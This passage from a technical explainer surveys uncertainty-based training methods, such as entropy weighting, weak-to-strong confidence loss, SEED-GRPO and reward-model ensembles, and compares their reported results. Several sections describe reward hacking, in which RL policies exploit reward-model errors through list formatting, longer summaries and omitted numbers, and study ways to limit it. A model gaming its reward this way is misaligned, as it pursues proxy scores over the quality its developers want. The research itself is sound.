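The equal mathematics scores on Qwen3-4B are weak evidence about whether the weighting slows learning, because standard training raised that score by only one point. Qwen2.5-32B is a better test because it gained 22.7 points with standard training. It gained 21.7 with entropy weighting, so the method kept nearly all of the improvement. With a KL penalty, which also limits forgetting, the same model scored 53.6. The trade-off was less favourable for tool use, where standard training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 60.5 to 61.4 and entropy weighting raised it to 60.8.

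### When the label is right and the model is confidently wrong

Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, not on the label, so the weight in the worked example is 0.07 whether the model's most probable word or the example's word is correct. If a model assigns 97% probability to an outdated drug dose and the training data give the new one, the correction gets 7% of its usual weight. Entropy weighting therefore protects the confident errors that a developer would most want to remove. Diao and colleagues advise against using the method to correct outdated facts and warn that it also preserves confident hallucinations.

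One of the paper's own experiments suggests that low-entropy tokens can be necessary for learning. After fine-tuning without the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, Qwen3-4B scored 65.6 in mathematics, lower than before fine-tuning.

A method called RankTuner makes the opposite choice, at least in its basic form. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, compare the rank of the example's token in the model's list of candidates with the rank they would expect given the model's uncertainty. A token that ranks much lower than expected gets more weight:

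scale ≈ (*p* × *s*)^(−*K*),

where *p* is the probability of the example's token, *s* is an estimate of the expected rank based on entropy, and *K* is an exponent that gets smaller as the ranks get larger. In the worked example, *s* is 1.03. If the example's word ranks second, *K* is about 0.40 and the scale is about 13. With 20 equally likely words, it is only about 1.1.

In their mathematics experiments, however, Yu and colleagues also multiplied the scale by *p*, which reverses the effect for a confident conflict:

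| Method | Weight on the confident conflict | Weight when 20 words are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning | 0.07 | 1 |
| RankTuner, scale alone | About 13 | About 1.1 |
| RankTuner, as used for mathematics | 0.02 | About 0.06 |

After training on 10,000 mathematics examples, Qwen3-8B solved 72.4% of problems on the MATH benchmark with RankTuner and 55.2% with entropy weighting, compared with 65.1% before training. A method called DFT, which weights tokens by the probability that the model already gives them, reached 70.9%. DFT gives very little weight to confident conflicts, so most of RankTuner's advantage probably comes from the factor *p* rather than from training harder on confident errors. In a further test on another model, removing the part of RankTuner's formula that favours improbable tokens slightly improved accuracy on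 single attempts but reduced the gains when the model had many attempts.

The ranking of methods also depends on the data. In experiments by Diao and colleagues, DFT lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics score to 63.5, below the 69.3 for entropy weighting. They used different models and example answers, and either could explain the reversal.

Training more on uncertain tokens can also mean training more on noise. Yu and colleagues inserted noise into training text and looked at the 10% of tokens that each method weighted most heavily. Those tokens included 55% of the noise under entropy weighting and 26% under RankTuner. A model is often uncertain about a meaningless token because the preceding text doesn't make it predictable, and more training can't change that.

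Before choosing a weight, a developer could have people review roughly 100 confident conflicts from the training data and sort them by cause. If the model's most likely token is usually another acceptable wording, or the labels are often wrong, reducing the weight loses little. If most of the conflicts are factual corrections, those examples need at least their full weight, and the developer needs another way to limit forgetting.

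### Letting a confident student override its labels

Reducing the weight of a conflict limits how much the model learns from the label, but the label remains the target. An older method changes the target. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) studied how a strong model could learn from a weaker supervisor without copying its mistakes, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels.

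Their auxiliary confidence loss mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction:

target = (1 − *α*) × supervisor's label + *α* × student's prediction, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement an 80% chance of being true and the student gives it 10%. The student's prediction rounds to 0, so with *α* = 0.5 the target is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. This target is below 0.5, so it still favours "false", whereas training on the supervisor's label alone would pull the student towards "true". *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) uses *α* = 0.75 for large students and 0.5 for others, and raises *α* from zero over the first 20% of training so that the student learns mainly from the supervisor's labels at first.

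Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median across 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But the loss slightly hurt small students, and on some datasets it helped little or reduced accuracy.

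Later results are mixed. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2 to supervise a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters:

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 supervisor | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Student, supervisor's labels only | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Student with confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Student choosing labels by estimated knowledge | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
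| Student trained on correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

On the science questions in SciQ, the confidence loss raised the share of the gap recovered from 46% to 61%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it left the student less accurate than its supervisor. With a stronger supervisor, the loss helped on BoolQ and made almost no difference on CosmosQA. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) used a lower *α* of 0.2 with GPT-2 students and found only a slight improvement.

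The problem arises partly because the confidence loss uses little information about confidence. Rounding turns a 51% prediction and a 99% prediction into the same target, and *α* is the same for both. If the student is wrong and the supervisor is right, the loss reinforces the student's mistake.

The fourth row of the table shows a more selective approach, in which Lang and colleagues trained the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. When the estimate is above 80%, the student learns from its own label. Below that, it learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This gave the best result on all three datasets, but the developer needs other questions with known answers to train the estimate.

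### Smaller reinforcement learning updates when answers disagree

In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers are the training examples, and a verifier can supply much better feedback than a weak supervisor. The natural quantity to adjust is the advantage, which sets how strongly GRPO reinforces or discourages each answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEED-GRPO*, reduce it when the answers to a prompt have high semantic entropy:

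adjusted advantage = advantage × *f*(*α* × semantic entropy / maximum semantic entropy).

One argument for smaller updates on uncertain examples is that widely varying answers indicate a problem beyond the model's current ability, where a large update could fit noise. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. For mathematics, two answers have the same meaning if their final results match. Computing semantic entropy needs no extra samples, because GRPO already generates several answers to each prompt.

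The default is a linear *f* with *α* = 0.02. If *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, the simplest linear form that leaves updates unchanged when the model is certain, this setting can reduce an update by at most 2%. Suppose a prompt has eight answers, two right and six wrong in different ways. Chen and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, so a right answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Semantic entropy is above 90% of its maximum, which reduces the advantage to about 0.736.

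So small a change is unlikely to explain the reported gain. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sampling eight answers per prompt, the best run averaged 56.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for the same algorithm without the adjustment. Three features of the experiments suggest that much of the gap has other causes:

- Across three runs at the default setting, the average was between 54% and 55%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The comparison figure for the unadjusted algorithm has no such range.
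- Setting *α* to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 gave averages of 52.7%, 56.6% and 54.6%. It would be surprising if changing the largest possible reduction from 1% to 2% were worth four points, and much less surprising if runs simply vary by that much.
- The best run with eight answers per prompt trained for 928 steps, while the unadjusted algorithm trained for 400. After 384 steps, SEED-GRPO scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and 81.4% on MATH. The unadjusted algorithm scored 43.3% and 80.0%.

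These experiments therefore can't settle whether reducing updates on uncertain prompts is a good idea. A fair test would use a larger *α*, equal training time and several runs of each method.

### Why disagreement can be worth learning from

Zhang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) that this kind of adjustment suppresses the prompts a model could learn the most from. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, but semantic entropy is computed without rewards. Suppose a model gives eight answers to each of two prompts. On the first, four answers are right and four share a single wrong result. On the second, the answers split evenly between two wrong results. Semantic entropy is 0.69 in both cases, but the first prompt gives GRPO the clearest possible contrast between right and wrong, while every advantage on the second is zero.

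The problem is worse when a verifier checks only the final result. If all eight answers agree, semantic entropy is zero and the adjustment leaves the prompt at full strength, even though equal rewards give GRPO no learning signal. A prompt can provide a signal only if its answers contain at least two different results, which means its semantic entropy is above zero.

The other objection is that semantic entropy counts different meanings without measuring how different they are. A nearly right answer and a completely wrong one each count as one more meaning, although they may push the model's parameters in very different directions.

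The proposed replacement, Geometric-aware Calibrated Policy Optimization (GCPO), multiplies each advantage by two weights:

disagreement weight = 1 − *a* × (semantic spread)²

reward weight = 1 + *a* × (reward spread).

The simpler version measures semantic spread as the average distance between the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The other version groups answers by meaning and measures how far the groups lie from their common centre. Reward spread is the total distance of the rewards from their average, divided by its maximum. The strength *a* equals a base value divided by the logarithm of the number of answers.

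With eight answers and a base value of 0.6, which did well in the tests, *a* is about 0.29. Four right answers and four wrong ones give the maximum reward spread, so the reward weight is 1.29. If the semantic spread is 0.5, the disagreement weight is 1 − 0.29 × 0.25 = 0.93. The product is 1.20, so the prompt gets a 20% larger update, whereas SEED-GRPO would shrink the update slightly. GCPO still reduces updates for widely scattered answers, but a large reward spread can outweigh the reduction.

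Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The NarrativeQA and Qasper columns show accuracy, and the HotpotQA column shows F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer.

| Method | NarrativeQA | Qasper | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.2 | 11.6 | 50.0 |
| GRPO with semantic entropy | 71.8 | 13.3 | 57.3 |
| GCPO, distance between answers | 72.6 | 13.7 | 60.0 |
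| GCPO, distance between groups | 73.8 | 13.9 | 60.8 |

Semantic entropy accounted for most of the improvement over plain GRPO, so it did not fail here, despite the paper's title. The two versions of GCPO added between 0.4 and 3.5 points. The theoretical objection to semantic entropy is sound, but the flaw reduced performance only modestly on these tasks.

The evidence is weaker for mathematics. On the MATH500 benchmark, the version that uses distances between answers scored 74.7%, compared with 68.5% for a reimplementation of the semantic entropy adjustment. But Chen and colleagues had reported 75.4% for SEED-GRPO with a model of the same size, and 74.2% for the algorithm with no uncertainty adjustment. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* offers a plausible reason for the smaller benefit. Two solutions may be almost identical even though an error makes one of them wrong, while two very different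 solutions may both be correct. Distance in meaning is then a poor guide to which prompts are informative.

### Comparing the model's forecast with the outcome

Semantic entropy can't pick out confident errors. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the same name that uses the mismatch between how the model expected its answer to do and how a verifier scored it. After each answer, but before the verifier scores it, the researchers ask the model whether the answer will succeed. The model can predict success or failure, or say that it is unsure.

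| Forecast | Outcome | Name | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | Confident success | 1 |
| Success | Failure | Overconfident failure | 1 + *α* |
| Failure | Success | Underconfident success | 1 + *α* |
| Failure | Failure | Aware failure | 1 |

With the default *α* = 1, a wrong forecast doubles the answer's weight in training. Entropy weighting does the opposite, changing the model least when it is confident and the label contradicts it. The larger weight is easier to justify here because the contradiction comes from checking the model's own answer, not from someone else's choice of words.

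The single-turn experiments trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with SDPO, a self-distillation method in which the model acts as its own teacher after receiving information it lacked when it answered. To help show what caused any improvement, one control gave the same total extra weight to randomly chosen answers, and another gave extra weight to every failure. The table shows results for *α* = 1 with prediction-based weighting. The overconfident-failure rate is the share of predicted successes that failed, measured over the last five training steps.

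| Training | Science accuracy | Science overconfident-failure rate | Tool-use accuracy | Tool-use overconfident-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO alone | 63.0% | 34.2% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| Extra weight on random answers | 65.4% | 33.3% | 58.2% | 36.3% |
| Extra weight on all failures | 65.1% | 25.0% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Extra weight on wrong forecasts | 64.0% | 23.9% | 58.2% | 33.6% |

Emphasizing answers whose forecasts were wrong improved the model's forecasts, but random weighting raised accuracy at least as much. On science questions, simply emphasizing failures gave most of the forecasting benefit, which makes sense because overconfident failures were far more common than underconfident successes. On tool use, emphasizing wrong forecasts worked clearly better than either random weighting or emphasizing failures.

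In conversations with a simulated user, the model's usual mistake was to predict failure for responses that a judge model then scored as successes. A rule that emphasized only failures would have missed these unexpected successes. Prospective Hindsight raised average performance under all three training methods tested, by 3.9 to 15.3 points.

A higher weight can make the model's forecasts less informative. In one of the conversation experiments, *α* = 2 produced the lowest overconfident-failure rate in its group, at 2.5%, but the model had begun to predict failure almost every time. A model that rarely predicts success has few chances to be overconfident. A developer should therefore track how often the model predicts success and how often its forecasts are right, as well as the failure rate among predicted successes.

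The method also has the limits of the underlying training algorithm. Under GRPO, it can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because identical answers get the same reward, which makes their advantage zero, and doubling zero has no effect. Correcting such errors requires another source of contrast, such as a correct answer written by a person or a stronger model. And if the verifier accepts a wrong answer that the model was sure of, the method treats that answer as a confident success.

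### Generating examples at the edge of a model's ability

Uncertainty can also decide which examples exist in the first place. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of a model without any human-written tasks. One copy, the challenger, writes questions, and the other, the solver, tries to answer them. The challenger earns the highest reward for questions on which the solver is about 50% sure:

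uncertainty reward = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|,

where *p* is the share of the solver's samples that give its most common answer. With eight samples, the reward is 1 if four agree, 0.5 if six agree and 0 if all eight agree. If all eight answers differ, *p* is 1/8 and the reward is 0.25. The formula therefore favours questions that are neither too easy nor hopeless, and a separate penalty discourages repetition.

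Training alternates between the two copies. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a later system built on the R-Zero code, in which the challenger trains for 5 steps and the solver then trains for 10 on the new questions. The solver's accuracy drops sharply each time harder questions arrive, as the designers intended. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.5 on general reasoning. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the R-Zero project page lists a gain of 3.8 points on general reasoning after three rounds.

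The labels can be wrong because no one supplies the correct answers, and the solver's most common answer becomes the label. The challenger earns the most reward for questions on which only half of the solver's samples support that label. If the most common answer is a misconception, training makes it more common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards based on agreement among a model's own answers or on its confidence. It found that performance first rose and then fell, and such training worked only when the model's initial confidence matched its correctness.

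The uncertainty reward also can't distinguish a hard question from an ambiguous one. An ambiguous question may split the solver's answers four to four and earn the challenger the full reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies models that use tools with images, makes the related criticism that the reward measures how confused the solver is, not whether the question would teach it to use tools better.

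Several later methods add a second check. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps the majority-vote labels but filters questions by difficulty and by the ratio of votes for the two most common answers. This can remove questions with a four-to-four split, where the label is little better than a random pick between two answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement between several versions of the solver. Such disagreement is closer to epistemic uncertainty, as in an ensemble, but versions of one model can still share a misconception.

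These methods use uncertainty to choose which questions to generate. A developer could also use it to decide how strongly to augment existing examples, by setting how many variants to make or how heavily to alter them. Unlike R-Zero's approach, making more variants of examples the model finds hard doesn't require the solver to vote on the answer, because a careful rewording keeps the original label. But if that label is wrong, every variant repeats the error, so the examples that will get the most variants most need their labels checked first.

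## Acting on an unsure reward model

The weighting methods above mostly assume the reward is correct. In RLHF, the reward is only a reward model's prediction, which can be badly wrong for a new kind of answer. A developer who can tell where the reward model is unsure can lower the reward there or use a better, more expensive judge.

### Why training finds the reward model's mistakes

Suppose a language model can produce 100 equally good answers to a prompt. The reward model correctly scores 90 of them at 1 and overrates the other ten at 2. The average score is 1.1, so each overrated answer has an advantage of 0.9 before any scaling, and training makes it more common. If the reward model had underrated those ten answers instead, training would have made them rarer, which does little harm because the other 90 are just as good. Reinforcement learning therefore selects for overestimates, even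 when the reward model's errors average out to zero.

Training also moves the model's answers away from the kind that people compared, on which the reward model is more reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted the answers generated during training by whether the reward model's training data supported every token in context. They paired each answer with one from the initial model. The reward model picked the better answer 75.9% of the time when the data supported both answers, but 58.1% otherwise. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on.

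The eventual result is overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers' true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established a way to study this without paying people for every judgment. A "gold" reward model stands in for human judges and labels the data used to train a second reward model, the proxy. Researchers then train a policy, the language model that generates the answers, against the proxy and score its outputs with the gold model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model and then declined.

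A KL penalty limits this drift, but it penalizes a change equally whether or not the reward model scores it accurately. A penalty based on the reward model's uncertainty could leave the policy free to change where the reward is reliable.

### Lowering the reward when an ensemble disagrees

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used their disagreement as the uncertainty signal. They compared three rules for combining the scores:

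mean rule: reward = average score

worst-case rule: reward = lowest score

variance penalty: reward = average score − *λ* × variance of the scores,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Under the mean rule, one member that greatly overrates an answer can still pull its reward up. The worst-case rule prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, but it throws away every score except the lowest.

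If eight members of a ten-member ensemble score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1, the mean rule gives 1.4 and the worst-case rule gives −1. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of the squared deviations by the number of members, which makes the variance 1.44. With *λ* = 0.5, the score after the variance penalty is 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68.

Their main experiments used five proxy reward models with 44 million parameters each and a gold model with 7 billion. In one condition, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They first tested the rules in best-of-*n* sampling, where the policy generates *n* answers and the reward model picks one. With up to 12,500 answers to choose from, the gold score never declined under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it did decline under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

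Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which reduced performance significantly. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule but only about 20% under a variance penalty with *λ* = 0.1. The variance penalty evidently kept the policy away from answers on which the members disagreed.

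Before using any of these rules, a developer has to make the members' scores comparable. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 3 to all of its scores for that prompt changes none of its predictions. Two members can therefore give very different scores while agreeing exactly on how much better one answer is than the other. The variance penalty would count that gap as uncertainty, and the worst-case rule would tend to follow whichever member scores lower overall. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

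Training can also use uncertainty about the reward to shrink the update instead of lowering the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reweights the advantages in GRPO so that unreliable rewards have less influence, and reports less reward hacking than with standard GRPO. This is similar to scaling updates by the policy's semantic entropy, except that the uncertainty is about the reward. Shrinking the update slows learning from an uncertain answer without steering the policy away from it, as a lower reward would.

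### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from a single formula. Imagine an adversary who wants to make the reward as low as possible by giving more weight to the ensemble's low scores. The adversary must pay a price for departing from equal weights, equal to *β* times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The lowest total of weighted average and price is

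adjusted reward = −*β* ln(average of e^(−score/*β*)).

In the ensemble of ten with *β* = 1, the adversary's best choice is to raise the total weight on the two low scores from 20% to 83%. This lowers the weighted average to −0.50. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.93 for changing the weights gives an adjusted reward of 0.43.

When *β* is very large, moving any weight costs too much and the formula gives the mean. As *β* approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which is the worst-case rule. If the scores follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, the formula becomes

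adjusted reward = mean − variance / (2*β*),

which is the variance penalty with *λ* = 1/(2*β*). Hahami and colleagues set *β* equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty for simplicity, leaving no separate *λ* to tune.

They estimate the variance by dividing by one less than the number of members, which gives 1.6 in the example. The Gaussian form and the exact formula then compare as follows:

| *β* | Exact formula | Gaussian form |
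|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.60 |

At *β* = 1, the Gaussian form gives a reward that is slightly too high because two members score far below the rest. At *β* = 0.2, it gives −2.6, which no weighted average of the ten scores could produce because it is below all of them. In this example, this happens whenever *β* is below about 0.33.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian form as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores isn't enough to estimate the shape of a distribution in detail. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. But KL coefficients are often small, which makes *λ* large. The coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues would set *λ* to 50, which is 500 times the 0.1 they used when measuring variance during training. The ensemble of ten would then give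 the answer a reward of −78.6.

The exact formula always stays within the range of the scores, but at *β* = 0.01 it gives −0.98, so it is practically the worst-case rule. The argument for tying the two coefficients together is theoretical, with no training experiments to support it, so a developer would do better to tune the uncertainty penalty separately.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

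If all ten members score a bad answer 2, the variance is zero and every one of these rules gives a reward of 2. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this kind of shared error happens in practice. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They could then compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

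Different pretraining helped. When the largest reward models chose the best of several summaries, an evaluator preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 90% for one that did not. But even the more diverse ensembles rewarded the same bad habits during reinforcement learning:

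- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists. In the human preference data, about 8% of answers had that format, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries of forum posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases near their training data but underestimate it far away, where the members all extrapolate in the same direction. Training a policy pushes its answers far from that data. The evaluator can also share the reward models' errors. An evaluator fine-tuned on the same preference data as the reward models detected less reward hacking than an independent language model did, so a developer should measure success with a judge that was not trained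 on that data.

Newer tests point the same way. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained five reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ensemble's disagreement was about the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese and Japanese, so it failed to flag the unfamiliar material. Sun and colleagues then trained a policy with each rule and recorded how often a judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4o:

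| Reward | Training steps before the peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| Single model that outputs a distribution | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline by about 250 steps without clearly improving the best policy. PURM, the method in the last row, predicts a mean and a spread for each answer's reward. It treats an answer as uncertain when its reward distribution overlaps heavily with those of other answers, and subtracts a multiple of that overlap from the answer's reward. Multiplying the overlap by 10 worked well, but multiplying it by 50 kept the policy from learning a stable strategy.

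PURM would give one of its smallest penalties to an answer that the reward model confidently places far above all others, even if the answer's high score is a mistake. The penalty shrinks as the overlap between reward distributions falls, and two distributions with a spread of 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means are equal, but only 0.14 if the means are 4 apart.

Using unrelated models as judges does not guarantee independent errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four models from different developers, one of which was the policy itself. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell while the average verdict kept rising. The experiment used only the mean verdict. Penalizing disagreement might have helped, but not against errors that all four judges shared. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points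 out that, in general, adding correlated judges increases the number of votes more than the amount of information.

One alternative is to measure how far an answer lies from the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues assign the lowest possible value to any token the data do not support and leave the other values unchanged. In their experiments, this prevented overoptimization better than the methods they compared it with. It should catch an error that all members of an ensemble share if the error involves unfamiliar text. It would probably miss the list habit, because lists appear in 8% of the preference data, so the data support their tokens.

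### Asking a better judge

Any penalty for uncertainty also discourages good answers of an unfamiliar kind, because it gives the developer no new information about whether an answer is good. A stronger judge can supply that information. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Georgia Tech and Amazon, describes a system that calls such a judge only for the comparisons its reward model is unsure about. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, reasons at length before giving a verdict, which makes it accurate but far too slow to score every answer during training.

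The reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads two answers to the same prompt and predicts how much better one is than the other. Predicting the difference directly avoids arbitrary offsets between scores. The model also reports two kinds of uncertainty. A predicted difference near zero indicates aleatoric uncertainty, since people might reasonably prefer either answer. The model estimates epistemic uncertainty using SNGP, which measures how far its internal representation of the pair lies from those of its training pairs. SNGP needs only one model and one pass per pair.

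The router uses only the epistemic part of the reward model's uncertainty. A better judge may well be able to tell which answer is better when the pair is unfamiliar to the reward model, but calling it achieves little when the two answers are about equally good, since it will also rate them about equal. When epistemic uncertainty is above a set threshold, the judge's verdict replaces the reward model's prediction.

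Xu and colleagues compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the system picked the better answer on two benchmarks for reward models:

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Routing by uncertainty | Random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
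| | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so uncertainty routing takes more time than random routing for the same number of calls. It still did better on RewardBench when compared by time, reaching 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

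Routing by uncertainty still misses errors that the reward model makes confidently. The hard part of RM-Bench contains pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, and the reward model alone picked the better answer only 44.9% of the time, below chance. Sending 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised this to 65.3%, while the judge alone reached 78.9%. Many of the remaining errors must be on pairs that looked familiar enough to keep the reward model's uncertainty below the threshold.

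For the downstream test, Xu and colleagues trained policies on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers per prompt. They set each answer's advantage to its average predicted difference from the other three, which let them use the pairwise model directly. The policies then answered open-ended questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which measure how often a judge model prefers their answers to reference answers. The AlpacaEval figures correct for answer length.

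| Reward during training | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 24.5% | 22.31% |
| Reward model only | None | 28.1% | 25.40% |
| Routing by uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% |
| Random routing | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% |
| Routing by uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% |
| Random routing | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% |

Uncertainty routing did better than random routing at both budgets, but the gains are much smaller than those on the reward benchmarks and may be within the variation between training runs. With 6.4% of pairs sent to the judge at random, the policy scored 1.6 points lower on Arena-Hard than with no judge, and replacing some verdicts with those of a more accurate judge shouldn't lower the score. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, random routing at its smallest budget tied for the best score.

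### Why the gap between scores can be a poor guide

A router needs an uncertainty signal, and the cheapest candidate is the margin between the two highest scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested it with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and the system returned the one with the highest score. For 25% of prompts, the router could consult reference scores and return the truly best answer instead. The table shows the average quality of the returned answers on 500 prompts, and how far each method got from random routing towards perfect routing:

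| How the router chose prompts | Average quality | Share of the achievable gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest margin | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest stated interval | 0.808 | 26% |
| Perfect choice | 0.836 | 100% |

The judge gives each score with a stated interval, a range that should contain the true quality 95% of the time. The intervals contained it only 74% of the time, so they were badly calibrated, but their width still helped identify the prompts where a better judge would make a difference. On a separate set of mathematics problems, the relationship between interval width and the gain from a better judge was about half as strong.

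The Georgia Tech and Amazon router does not use margins, so its success is consistent with the 5% for margins. Its results also look more modest on Landesberg's scale. On RM-Bench, the judge was about 20 points more accurate than the reward model. A perfect router could therefore match the judge's 88.1% by sending it only the pairs that it alone got right, about 20% of the total. With 26.7% of pairs sent, uncertainty routing scored 3.1 points more than random routing, while perfect routing would have scored at least 14.6 points more. The router captured at most 21% of the achievable gain, close to the figure for interval width. The same calculation for RewardBench, with 24.1% of pairs sent, gives at most 59%.

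Margins probably did so badly mainly because of ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and on 99% of the 500 prompts at least two answers shared the top score, which made the margin zero. SNGP, by contrast, gives a continuous measure. Ties are a common problem when a judge scores each item separately. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a judge's separate scores tied on half of the pairs, while its rankings of the same material tied on only 2.7%.

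One way to reduce ties is to score each answer several times and average the scores. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, gave 87% of the improvement in accuracy with 23% of the extra calls.

A margin also leaves out how much a mistake would cost. Landesberg breaks the value of consulting a better judge into two factors:

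expected gain = chance that the judge is wrong × quality lost when it is wrong.

Suppose a judge has a 50% chance of choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers, and that mistake would lose 0.02 in quality. The expected gain from a second opinion is 0.01. On another prompt, the judge has only a 20% chance of being wrong, but a mistake would lose 0.30, so the expected gain is 0.06. A router that selects prompts with small margins would tend to pick the first prompt, where the expected gain is smaller.

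Interval width correlated much more strongly with the size of the loss (0.34) than with whether the judge was wrong (0.08). The reward benchmarks don't capture this distinction because they count every wrong choice equally. A router that does well on them could still use many of its calls on mistakes that hardly matter.

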